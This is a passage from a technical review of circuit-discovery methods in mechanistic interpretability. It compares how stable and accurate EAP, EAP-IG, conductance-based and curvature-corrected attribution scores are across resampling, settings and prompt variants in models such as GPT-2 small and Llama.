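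The prompts probably matter as well. They all use a single template, and Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the model preferred a person after the clean prompt and an inanimate noun after the corrupted one. This removed about half of the 9,532 pairs for each model. For the discovery set, they also required a minimum difference between the two prompts, which excluded only 21 to 46 more pairs per model. The single template and the filters should make the effects more similar from pair to pair, and averaging over hundreds of nouns should make the metric depend less on particular words.

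They also merged edges before ranking them, counting a head's query, key and value inputs as one connection. Replacing a query edge with a key edge between the same two components therefore doesn't lower the overlap. The 1,342 connections in GPT-2 small correspond to 3,188 edges as counted elsewhere.

Three seeds give only three pairs of circuits for each model and size, compared with 4,950 for 100 bootstrap datasets. The result is still good evidence that EAP-IG can give a stable circuit, but it doesn't show that the scores were accurate. Because of the filtering, the conclusion also applies only to prompts on which the model behaves as intended.

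### Changing the settings instead of the data

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. The next table shows how the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small changed. The reference is a 20-edge circuit from EAP-IG, with gradients averaged over steps between the two inputs, scores summed over the pairs, and patches taken from the corrupted prompts. (Summing gives the same ranking as averaging.) The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the circuit sizes and the reported Jaccard indices.

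| Change | Edges | Shared with reference | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median instead of sum | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Mean activation instead of the corrupted one | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Mean activation at each word position | 21 | 18 | 0.78 |
| Gradients only at the clean and the corrupted input | 19 | 16 | 0.70 |
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 0.39 |
| EAP-IG with steps between activations | 5 | 1 | 0.04 |

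The last three rows change only the estimator. The pairs, the question and the exact effects of the edges stay the same, so the circuits differ because the estimators make different errors on average. Bootstrapping any one estimator would not reveal these errors. The EAP circuit is less different than its index of 0.39 suggests, because 9 of its 12 edges are also in the reference circuit. The last circuit is very different, with only one of its five edges in the reference circuit.

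The first three changes alter the quantity being measured. An edge's median effect can differ from its mean effect, and patching in an average activation measures the effect of replacing the edge's value with a typical one instead of the one from a particular corrupted prompt. Exact measurements of two such quantities could differ without either being wrong.

Changing the question can affect the circuit much more than it did in this example. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the median instead of the sum gave a 6-edge circuit that shared only 2 edges with the usual 7-edge circuit. Their Jaccard index is 0.18, lower than the average of 0.34 from resampling the data.

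The same issue arises in noise experiments. Méloux and colleagues replaced the corrupted prompts with clean prompts with random noise added to their word embeddings, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, stronger noise generally led to higher circuit error and lower overlap on IOI and Greater-Than. Above an amplitude of 0.5, the circuits became more stable again but performed poorly. The relative spread of the results was greatest around 0.2, where the average error was still fairly low, so Méloux and colleagues recommend starting with this amplitude when testing a circuit's robustness.

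Each noise amplitude defines a different distribution of input pairs and therefore a different population effect. Circuits found at amplitudes 0.05 and 0.5 can differ even with exact effects and unlimited data. Stronger noise also makes the patches larger, which generally makes gradient estimates less accurate. The drop in overlap could come from a change in the true effects, from attribution error or from both. Drawing new noise at a fixed amplitude is closer to ordinary sampling, because it varies the corrupted input paired with the same clean prompt.

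Mahale tested far more combinations of settings, again with IOI in GPT-2 small. He varied the discovery method, the type of patching, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed that selects the prompts. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The average Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.14, and the median was 0.04.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A third of them had 10 edges and at least half had 200 or more, so about a third of all comparisons were between a 10-edge circuit and one at least 20 times as large. The index for such a pair couldn't exceed 0.05, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

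Mahale compared the influence of the settings by translating each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, for example that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and involves many components. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Holding the metric constant reduced this to 59.4%, while holding the seed constant reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

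This suggests that the choice of prompts matters much less than the choice of method, but it doesn't show that resampling is harmless. When all the other settings vary, most pairs of circuits would lead to different statements whether or not they share a seed. A researcher who has already fixed those settings needs to know how often the result changes when only the seed does. The statements are also so coarse that many edges can change without altering them.

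### When several circuits fit equally well

Even unlimited data and perfect estimates might not lead to a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found that mechanistic interpretability's own criteria don't guarantee a single explanation of a given behaviour, because incompatible circuits can meet them equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

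Non-identifiability and instability can occur separately. Suppose two circuits both have a faithfulness of 0.9, but the edges of the first have clearly larger population effects. A ranking by effect size then selects the first circuit in every large sample, so the result is stable even though the second circuit explains the behaviour equally well. Conversely, there may be only one good circuit, but a sample of 20 pairs may be too small to find it reliably.

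The two problems coincide when the alternatives are nearly tied in the ranking. Two edges with equal population effects swap places in half of all samples, however large the samples are. If the gap between the edges in the earlier example were 0.001 instead of 0.02, it would take a million pairs to reduce the risk of a swap to 0.6%.

Méloux and colleagues (2026) suggest that non-identifiability appears statistically as high variance. They also note that the Jaccard indices for GPT-2 small form several clusters, which could mean that the method switches between distinct but stable solutions. There are simpler explanations for the clusters. The index averages 0.67 for IOI and is always 1.00 for SVA, so combining the tasks would be enough to produce two clusters. Within IOI, the index can take only a limited number of values when circuits are small, and one edge near the threshold can add or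 remove a whole branch.

SVA in GPT-2 small is a better candidate for having two equally good circuits. Most settings selected the same single edge, with a circuit error of about 0.06. EAP-IG with steps between activations selected 21 edges, not including that one, and had an error of 0.05. However, both circuits have a reported KL divergence of 0 from the full model. If that value were exact, their predictions would be identical to the model's and their error would also be 0, so there may be a problem with the evaluation.

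Equal scores mean little if both circuits are bad. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, five settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all with a circuit error of 0.69 and the same KL divergence. These circuits probably score the same because none of them has much influence on the output.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide stronger evidence that different circuits can perform the same task. They compared circuits found on prompts from different frequency bands and tested each on the other bands. Circuits with an overlap as low as 0.37 produced equivalent outputs in every band. Within a model, the overlap between two circuits was almost unrelated to how well they worked on each other's prompts.

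Mahale found the opposite, with the behaviour of different circuits agreeing barely more than expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015). The two results are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input data, while Mahale also changed the patching, the metric and the size of the circuit, and there is little reason to expect a circuit of 10 edges to behave like one of 10,000.

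Punzo and colleagues looked for alternative circuits by removing all the edges of their circuit from the graph and running the discovery again. The best circuit they could build from the remaining edges had a faithfulness below 0.001 in all four models. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, faithfulness was at most 0.06. A completely separate backup circuit that EAP-IG could find is therefore unlikely. But one of the highest-ranked edges runs from the input to the first MLP layer. If nearly all the information about the verb passes through that edge, removing it would also disable any alternative routes further on, so there could still be several circuits that share the same beginning.

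A researcher can distinguish near-ties from ordinary sampling error by repeating the discovery with more pairs. If sampling error is the cause, four times as many pairs should roughly halve the share of edges that differ, raising an index of 0.43 to about 0.67. If the index barely rises, the competing edges may be almost tied. Testing the different circuits on the same new prompts then shows whether they explain the behaviour equally well.

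## Reducing the attribution error

A more accurate estimator removes only the instability that comes from attribution error. Several estimators improve on EAP, but researchers have tested them in different ways. Zhang and Wang compared their corrected scores with exact effects and measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuits. Wu and colleagues tested faithfulness and stability under resampling but not accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues tested only accuracy.

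### Changing the backward pass

The remedies that need the least compute still use one backward pass per pair, as EAP does, but change its calculation. Ordinary gradients underestimate the effects of attention partly because softmax weights must add up to 1. When one word gets less attention, others get more, which offsets some of the change. GIM removes this compensation from the backward pass. Another method, relevance patching (RelP), replaces the gradients with coefficients that divide each layer's output among its inputs.

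The evidence on GIM's accuracy is mixed. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But in their main comparison, which uses only the five components with the largest exact effects, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, it raised the error from 52% to 78%. They point out that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits, so measuring individual heads may not be a fair test. They left RelP out of the comparison because it works at a different granularity.

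### Averaging gradients along a path

EAP-IG replaces the gradient at the clean prompt with an average of gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. The model can't run on half a word, so the method blends the two prompts' word embeddings. Let $x^0$ be the embeddings of the corrupted prompt, $x^K$ those of the clean prompt, and $x^k$ the blend after $k$ of $K$ equal steps. Let $z_e^k$ be the vector that edge $e$ carries when the model runs on $x^k$, and $g_e^k$ the gradient of the metric with respect to that vector. In the form given by *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the score is

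$$\text{EAP-IG} = \big(z_e^0 - z_e^K\big)^\top\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_e^k .$$

Averaging the gradient over several steps helps when the metric is flat at the clean prompt. In the earlier example, where a patch lowers the logit difference from 4 to −2, the actual effect is −0.863. EAP estimates it as −0.106, while averaging over five steps gives −0.904.

Hanna and colleagues run EAP-IG with five steps and describe its runtime as similar to EAP's. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of how many edges the model has. On 100 prompts in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang measured 4.9 seconds for EAP-IG and 1.6 seconds for EAP.

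With the blends, researchers can also use the KL divergence as the metric, since its gradient is zero only at the clean prompt. *Beyond Patching* favors the KL divergence because researchers often judge circuits by it. However, Wu and colleagues got infinite values for Pythia-160M, where some probabilities were so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

Even with unlimited steps, EAP-IG doesn't generally converge to the exact effect, because blending the input changes all the edges together. The exact effect comes from changing one edge while the rest of the model still processes the clean prompt. Suppose two edges each carry the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is $a + b - ab$. The metric is 1 whenever either edge is 1, so patching one edge alone has an exact effect of 0. EAP also gives 0, because the gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which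 is 0 on the clean prompt. But along the blended path, $b$ falls together with $a$, so the average gradient approaches 0.5 as the number of steps grows, and EAP-IG's score for each edge approaches −0.5.

If the metric were $ab$ instead, so that the model needs both edges, patching either one would have an exact effect of −1. EAP would also give −1, while EAP-IG would again give −0.5. For both metrics, EAP-IG divides the total change of −1 equally between the edges. This is an attribution error by the definition used here, but it may be useful for building a circuit. A circuit that omits both redundant edges would fail, and this can't be detected from exact single-edge effects.

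Integrated gradients estimates a component's exact effect only when that component alone is moved and everything else is kept clean. Zhang and Wang use this version as a baseline. With 10 steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, it takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head exactly would take only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so there is little reason to use this version except as a baseline.

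### Weighting each step by how far the edge moves

EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, although an edge's vector may hardly change in one step and change a lot in the next. Conductance-based EAP (CEAP), the method Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies each gradient by the edge's change during that step:

$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(z_e^k - z_e^{k+1}\big)^\top g_e^k .$$

(The signs here match those of the exact effect. Wu and colleagues have the opposite signs because they move from the corrupted prompt to the clean one.) The two formulas give the same score if the edge changes by the same amount in every step. Both need the same passes through the model.

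Wu and colleagues justify the change with a property they call additive order preservation. Suppose the metric is a sum of separate branches, each depending on one edge. The exact effect of an edge is then the change in its branch. A scoring method preserves additive order if, ignoring signs, an edge with a larger exact effect always gets a larger score.

They prove that conductance has this property and give a counterexample for integrated gradients. In the counterexample, an input moves from 0 to 3. Over the three unit intervals, the edge in branch A moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the branch has slopes of 1, 0 and 1. The edge in branch B moves by 1 in each interval, and its branch always has a slope of 1/3.

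| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 2/3 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |

Integrated gradients rank branch A first because they ignore that its edge moved most while the slope was zero. (The paper prints 10/3 and 3 for the last row, which are both three times too large, but the order is the same.)

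The theorem concerns the ranking of edges for one input pair, so it doesn't prove anything about the variance of an edge's scores across pairs. It also applies only when the branches don't interact. In the example with two redundant edges, conductance gives each edge −0.5, as EAP-IG does. Wu and colleagues argue that additive functions are relevant to all models because the first-order Taylor expansion of any function is additive. But that expansion is accurate only for small changes, and attribution error is a problem because patches are often large.

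Still, equal weights could add variance. Suppose an edge contributes 0.4 in each half of the path on two prompts. On the first prompt, its value changes by 0.2 with a slope of 2 in the first half and by 0.8 with a slope of 0.5 in the second. On the other prompt, it changes by 0.5 with a slope of 0.8 in each half. Conductance gives 0.8 for both prompts, while integrated gradients give 1.25 for the first and 0.8 for the other. Wu and colleagues similarly describe EAP-IG as a noisy version of CEAP.

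### The resampling test

Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG in a resampling test. Across four sets of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. The test covered a range of circuit sizes for IOI, SVA and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B.

This is decent evidence that CEAP is more stable, since the pattern holds for several models and tasks. But each average comes from only four circuits, and the six comparisons aren't independent, because every circuit appears in three of them. The test also used 200 steps for both methods, so it doesn't show how CEAP would compare with EAP-IG at the usual five steps, the number Hanna and colleagues use.

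CEAP's circuits weren't consistently more faithful. For SVA in GPT-2 XL, they reached low unfaithfulness with fewer edges on nearly all templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than in that model were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because corrupting the excluded edges moves the remaining activations off the path along which the method calculated the scores. The resulting errors may outweigh any advantage of CEAP.

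A researcher who already uses EAP-IG can switch to CEAP with almost no extra computation. However, more stable circuits don't prove that the scores are more accurate, and the systematic error may well remain.

### Correcting for curvature

EAP drops every term of the Taylor expansion after the first. Zhang and Wang put the second-order term back:

$$\hat{S}_e^{\,\text{HVP}} = \hat{S}_e + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta .$$

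The Hessian $H$ is far too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$, known as a Hessian-vector product (HVP). A program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result. This adds one backward pass. In practice, the corrected estimate took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as the uncorrected one.

The second derivative has to cover the entire path from the patched component to the output. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function in three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The activation function's curvature is much easier to calculate, but correcting with it alone led to errors of more than 750%, far worse than no correction. Most of EAP's error therefore seems to come from how later layers respond to the patch.

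A second-order correction can also overshoot. The table shows this correction applied to the two earlier examples, where the metric is a probability and a patch lowers the logit difference.

| Method | 4 to −2 | 1 to −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | −0.863 | −0.612 |
| EAP | −0.106 | −0.590 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | −0.904 | −0.579 |
| HVP, 1 step | −0.412 | −0.999 |
| HVP, 5 steps | −0.888 | −0.623 |

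On the first prompt, one step moves the estimate about halfway to the correct value. On the second, EAP's estimate was already close, and the correction makes it much worse because the curvature changes sign between 1 and −2.

The multi-step version avoids this by dividing the patch into $K$ equal parts and recalculating the gradient and curvature at the start of each:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[\, \nabla Y_{k-1}^\top \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H_{k-1}\,\delta \,\right].$$

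Here $\nabla Y_{k-1}$ and $H_{k-1}$ are the gradient and Hessian after $k-1$ parts of the patch have been applied. The amount of computation grows in proportion to $K$, while the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

The next table shows how the correction changed the error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, measured as before, in some of Zhang and Wang's 14 combinations.

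| Model and task | No correction | 1 step | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction greatly reduces the attribution error for IOI in most models, but barely reduces it for factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error.

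The results for integrated gradients suggest that something other than curvature also contributes to the error. When only one head changes, enough steps should bring the estimate arbitrarily close to the exact effect. But for IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. This may be because the estimates and the exact measurements didn't refer to exactly the same intervention. If so, the errors in the table overstate how inaccurate the gradient methods are.

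The correction also improved the ranking of heads. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small rose from 27th to 12th place on IOI, although its corrected score of 0.40 was still about half its exact effect of 0.77. On Greater-Than, the estimates recovered an average of 83% of the true top five heads with five steps, up from 70%. Zhang and Wang did not test whether circuits became more stable under resampling.

### Flagging unreliable estimates, and the real cost

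The second-order term can also indicate which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as its size relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{S}_e|}.$$

A high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the name. At $\tilde{R} = 1$, the omitted term is as large as the estimate and could cancel it. Head 4.11 scored 1.32.

In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang used the score to find heads and neurons with relative errors above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those with large errors. Only 36% of the flagged components had large errors. From these figures, we can infer that only about 3% of the unflagged components did, so a low score is good evidence that a component doesn't have a large error.

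They recommend calculating the score for all components and correcting only the flagged ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with a threshold of 0.1, they report 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, using 28% of the compute. This saving is doubtful because the score contains $\delta^\top H \delta$, and half of that is the correction, so a researcher who has the score can correct the component with almost no extra compute. The score would be better used to decide where to take several steps or patch exactly.

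There is also a problem with correcting many components at once. Zhang and Wang suggest calculating one Hessian-vector product for all components together and reading off each component's part. But if $\delta$ contains the patches for all components, the part belonging to component $i$ is

$$\delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i = \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j .$$

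Only the first term belongs in the correction for patching component $i$ alone. The other terms describe interactions with other patches, which aren't made in that experiment. Zhang and colleagues measured these interaction terms for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI. The square root of the sum of their squares was typically 77 times as large as the first term.

An accurate correction therefore needs a separate Hessian-vector product for each component. In the same model, on factual recall, one such product took as long as about 15 exact patches. Some of the difference arose because the exact patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. At these speeds, patching a component exactly takes less time than correcting its estimate.

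### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

An exact patch can replace an estimate and also show how large that estimate's error was. If other estimates have similar errors, the researcher can correct those too. Zhang and colleagues call this approach Guided-AP and use it in two ways.

The version for a single prompt relies on errors that share a sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign in about half of the cases. The algorithm has four steps:

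1. Calculate gradient estimates for all neurons in a layer.
2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, chosen from across the range of estimates.
3. Add the median error of these 64 to every estimate without an exact measurement.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates exactly, and use the exact values.

Applying the same shift to all unmeasured neurons reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same time only on patching the neurons with the largest estimates. The shift probably matters little for small circuits, because it mainly improves the thousands of small estimates, and both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

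The version for many prompts is more relevant to circuit discovery, because it corrects averages. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts for each combination of model and task. They then added each head's average error on those prompts to its average estimate on 100 new prompts:

$$\text{corrected average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \hat{S}_{e,p} + \frac{1}{|C_e|}\sum_{p \in C_e} \big(S_{e,p} - \hat{S}_{e,p}\big),$$

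where $C_e$ is the set of calibration prompts on which they measured the head exactly. Heads without measurements kept their original averages.

On factual recall, the corrections reduced the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without exact measurements on the new prompts. They covered only 13% and 18% of the heads, respectively, so a small fraction of the heads must account for most of the error.

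This result is strong evidence that much of the supposed noise in gradient estimates is systematic. If a head's errors were independent across prompts and averaged zero, its errors on 50 prompts would not help predict its errors on 100 others, and the correction would only add noise. The correction can remove three quarters of the error only if roughly that much of it recurs from one set of prompts to the other. The errors on individual prompts may still vary a lot, but most of that variation averages out over 100 prompts.

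Learning the errors can be better than averaging the exact effects directly, because the errors may vary less. For the invented edge from earlier, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the exact effects 0.5, so ten exact measurements determine the average error to within about 0.09 but the average effect only to within about 0.16. With gradient estimates for thousands of further pairs, the corrected average is therefore more precise than the average of the ten exact effects. This advantage disappears if the errors vary as much as the effects. In the experiments, averaging the exact measurements directly gave errors 5.8 to 14.9 times as large as using the same measurements to correct the gradient estimates.

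### When learned corrections fail

For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correction increased the error of the averages by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias. On each calibration prompt, they prioritized the heads with the largest estimates, so they often measured a head only on prompts where its estimate was unusually large. Its errors on those prompts may differ considerably from its errors on typical prompts.

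A correction reduces the error only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.2 and the estimate from the measured prompts is 0.5, the corrected average is off by 0.3 in the other direction. Choosing the prompts for each edge at random would avoid bias in this estimate, but it requires deciding in advance which edges to measure.

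There was no clear improvement for SVA in either model or for IOI in Qwen3-8B. This may be partly because errors recur less on some tasks than on others. When Zhang and colleagues split the calibration prompts in half, the correlation between heads' average errors in the two halves was about 0.8 for factual recall, 0.7 for IOI and 0.6 for SVA.

The method also needs many prompts to be worthwhile. At 100 prompts, using the same computation for exact patches of the largest estimates always worked better. Where the correction helped, it took about 500 to 2,700 prompts to justify its computation, and many circuit analyses use fewer. For 100 pairs in GPT-2 small, patching the top 300 edges exactly takes 30,000 runs, or 30 seconds at the assumed 1,000 runs per second. This removes the attribution error for those edges, but it can't recover important edges that EAP ranked below the top 300.

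### Do better scores give better circuits?

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, is a standard test of circuit quality. It builds circuits of many sizes from a method's scores and summarises how well they reproduce the model's behaviour with two measures, CPR and CMD. CPR is the area under the curve of recovered performance, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without harmful edges may outperform the full model. CMD measures how far the circuits are from matching the model exactly, so lower is better. This makes CMD closer than CPR to faithfulness as defined here.

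How integrated gradients is implemented affects these results. *MIB* compares the usual EAP-IG with a variant that interpolates the activations of each layer separately, which takes more computation. The usual version had a higher CPR in nine of eleven settings, the same CPR in one, and a lower CPR in one.

Zhang and Wang ran the benchmark with their corrected scores, using a separate correction for each edge. The table shows CMD for all six settings they report. MCQA and ARC-Easy are multiple-choice tasks.

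| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | HVP, 1 step | HVP, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

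The five-step correction beats both EAP and EAP-IG in five of the six settings, so more accurate scores usually seem to give more faithful circuits. EAP-IG has a higher CPR than EAP in all six settings, but its CMD is better in only three and worse in all three Gemma settings. EAP-IG therefore improves on EAP if the goal is to recover the most performance, but not consistently if the goal is to match the model.

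The exception is IOI in Gemma-2-2B. The correction reduced the error for the top five heads from 16.5% to 9.1% with one step and 6.6% with five, but CMD rose from 0.045 to 0.051 and then 0.054, meaning the circuits became less faithful as the scores became more accurate. The comparison is not exact, because the accuracy figures are for heads and the circuits consist of edges. The circuits probably became less faithful because single-edge scores, even exact ones, don't show how edges work together when nearly everything else is corrupted.

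There is less direct evidence on stability. Of the corrections to path averages, curvature and learned errors, only CEAP has been tested by resampling. Removing systematic error should make circuits more stable when the error had given edges with different effects similar estimates. In the earlier example, two edges with exact averages of 1.0 and 0.6 had estimated averages of 0.30 and 0.28, and they swapped order in 31% of samples of 100 pairs. Suppose a researcher corrects both estimates using errors measured on ten separate pairs, and the two edges' errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs. The standard error of the difference rises from 0.04 to 0.14, but the gap widens from 0.02 to 0.4, so the edges swap in only about 0.2% of samples.

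But if the exact averages were 1.0 and 0.98, the gap would stay at 0.02 while the standard error rose to 0.14, and the edges would swap order in about 44% of samples. A learned correction can make nearly equal edges less stable because it is estimated from a small sample of its own. A bootstrap of such an analysis should also resample the calibration pairs, because keeping the correction fixed would make the circuit look more stable than it is.

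## Handling variation that belongs to the model

When an edge's exact effects vary between prompts, the variation may occur within one mechanism, or the dataset may mix prompts that the model handles in different ways. More data helps in the first case, but in the second it only gives a more precise average of effects from different mechanisms.

### A mean that describes neither group

Suppose an edge has an effect of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so its CV is 1, and no prompt has an effect near the mean. If the researcher separates the two groups, the effect no longer varies within either group, so one prompt from each is enough to measure the edge.

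An edge with normally distributed effects could have the same mean and standard deviation as an edge whose effects are a mixture. With 100 prompts, the averages of both edges have a standard error of 0.05, so bootstrapping the averages wouldn't reveal which edge is the mixture, but a histogram of each edge's effects would.

The mean of a mixture also depends on the proportion of each kind of prompt in the dataset. If an edge has an effect of 1 on some prompts and 0 on the rest, its mean effect is 0.5 in a 50/50 dataset and 0.8 when the first group makes up 80% of the data. Another edge with an effect of 0.6 on every prompt ranks above it in the 50/50 dataset and below it in the 80/20 dataset. With enough data, both rankings are stable, but each is wrong for one of the groups.

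Random sampling adds some instability because each group's share of the prompts varies from sample to sample. For the edge with effects of 0 and 1, this is the only reason the average varies. Drawing exactly 50 prompts from each group would remove this source of variation.

Researchers can easily find groups that don't exist. If they split the normally distributed effects of the edge at the median, the variance within the halves is 64% lower than the total, even though there is only one group. They should therefore define groups by something like the order of the names or the wording of the sentence, not by the effects the groups are meant to explain. Splitting 100 prompts at random would remove only about 1% of the variance on average, so if splitting them by some property removes half of it, that property is probably important.

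### Two groups of prompts in GPT-2 small

Wu and colleagues looked for groups by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, which belonged to the same task but came from different templates. For SVA in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with those in the other group.

The paper lists 30 templates for SVA but the circuits form only two groups, so the model doesn't seem to have a separate circuit for every template. The position of the noun that determines the verb may explain the two groups. In "The teachers the parent", this noun comes last, so its information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention heads must first move the information to the end of the prompt. Labelling the circuits by the position of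 this noun would test this explanation.

Wu and colleagues also swapped these two prompts' circuits, which had a Jaccard index of only 0.13. On the teachers prompt, the full model favoured the correct verb form by a probability difference of 0.12, and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07. With the senators circuit, the difference was −0.22. The teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators prompt, with a difference of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the full model. Wu and colleagues conclude from the negative result that a circuit can push the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. But a circuit that did nothing would leave the output at its value for the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which probably favours the wrong form. Unless that value is known, the result shows only that the senators circuit failed to transfer.

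Wu and colleagues tested whether sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to be zero, makes circuits more similar across templates. Earlier work had found smaller task circuits in sparse models, perhaps because the models had merged their methods for different templates. The test used two Python tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark and continuing the code after "else" or "elif". The best comparison is between a dense model and a sparse model that had similar overall performance but only 3.7 million nonzero parameters out of 110 million. In this comparison, circuits from different templates were no more similar in the sparse model. Their average Jaccard index on the quotation task was 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one, and on the other task it was 0.39 in both.

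Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between templates, but they also had more overlap between the two tasks. The sparser models may just use the same components for more purposes, without having found one method for all templates.

### Circuits that transfer in only one direction

Low overlap doesn't show whether a circuit from one group of prompts would work on another. Rai, Geva and Yao tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) on 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding (recalling which object is in a given box), addition and sequence completion. For example, the variants differ in the number of people in the sentence, the order of the names or the position of the box in a list.

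Each variant's circuit consists of the top 5% of edges as ranked by EAP-IG on 600 prompts. Each circuit was then run on 200 test prompts from another variant of the same task. A transfer counted as failed if the circuit's faithfulness was lower than that of the other variant's own circuit by more than a noise threshold. The table combines the results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

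| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 32% of the pairs transferred in both directions. This figure reflects entity binding more than tasks in general, because that task supplies three quarters of the pairs and each variant appears in many of them. All the sequence completion pairs transferred both ways, but only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs did.

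One-way transfer can occur without two different mechanisms, because a harder variant may need everything an easier one needs, plus something more. In Llama, for example, a circuit from a cluster of three-number sums also worked on two-number sums, but the reverse transfer failed. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms.

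The noise threshold may also be too low. It is calculated by resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed, so it ignores how much the circuit would change with another 600 discovery prompts from the same variant. Some of the failures could be due to this instability. A better threshold would come from finding two circuits for the same variant on separate samples of discovery prompts and comparing their faithfulness.

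The Jaccard index predicted transfer poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer at all.

### A faithful circuit can still be a mixture

A circuit with high faithfulness may describe more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues tested this by combining two tasks in one dataset. In Llama, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit from an equal mixture of both tasks, with the same number of edges, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

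This is possible because the mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the two separate circuits, which its faithfulness does not show. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition and 55% only in the one for entity binding.

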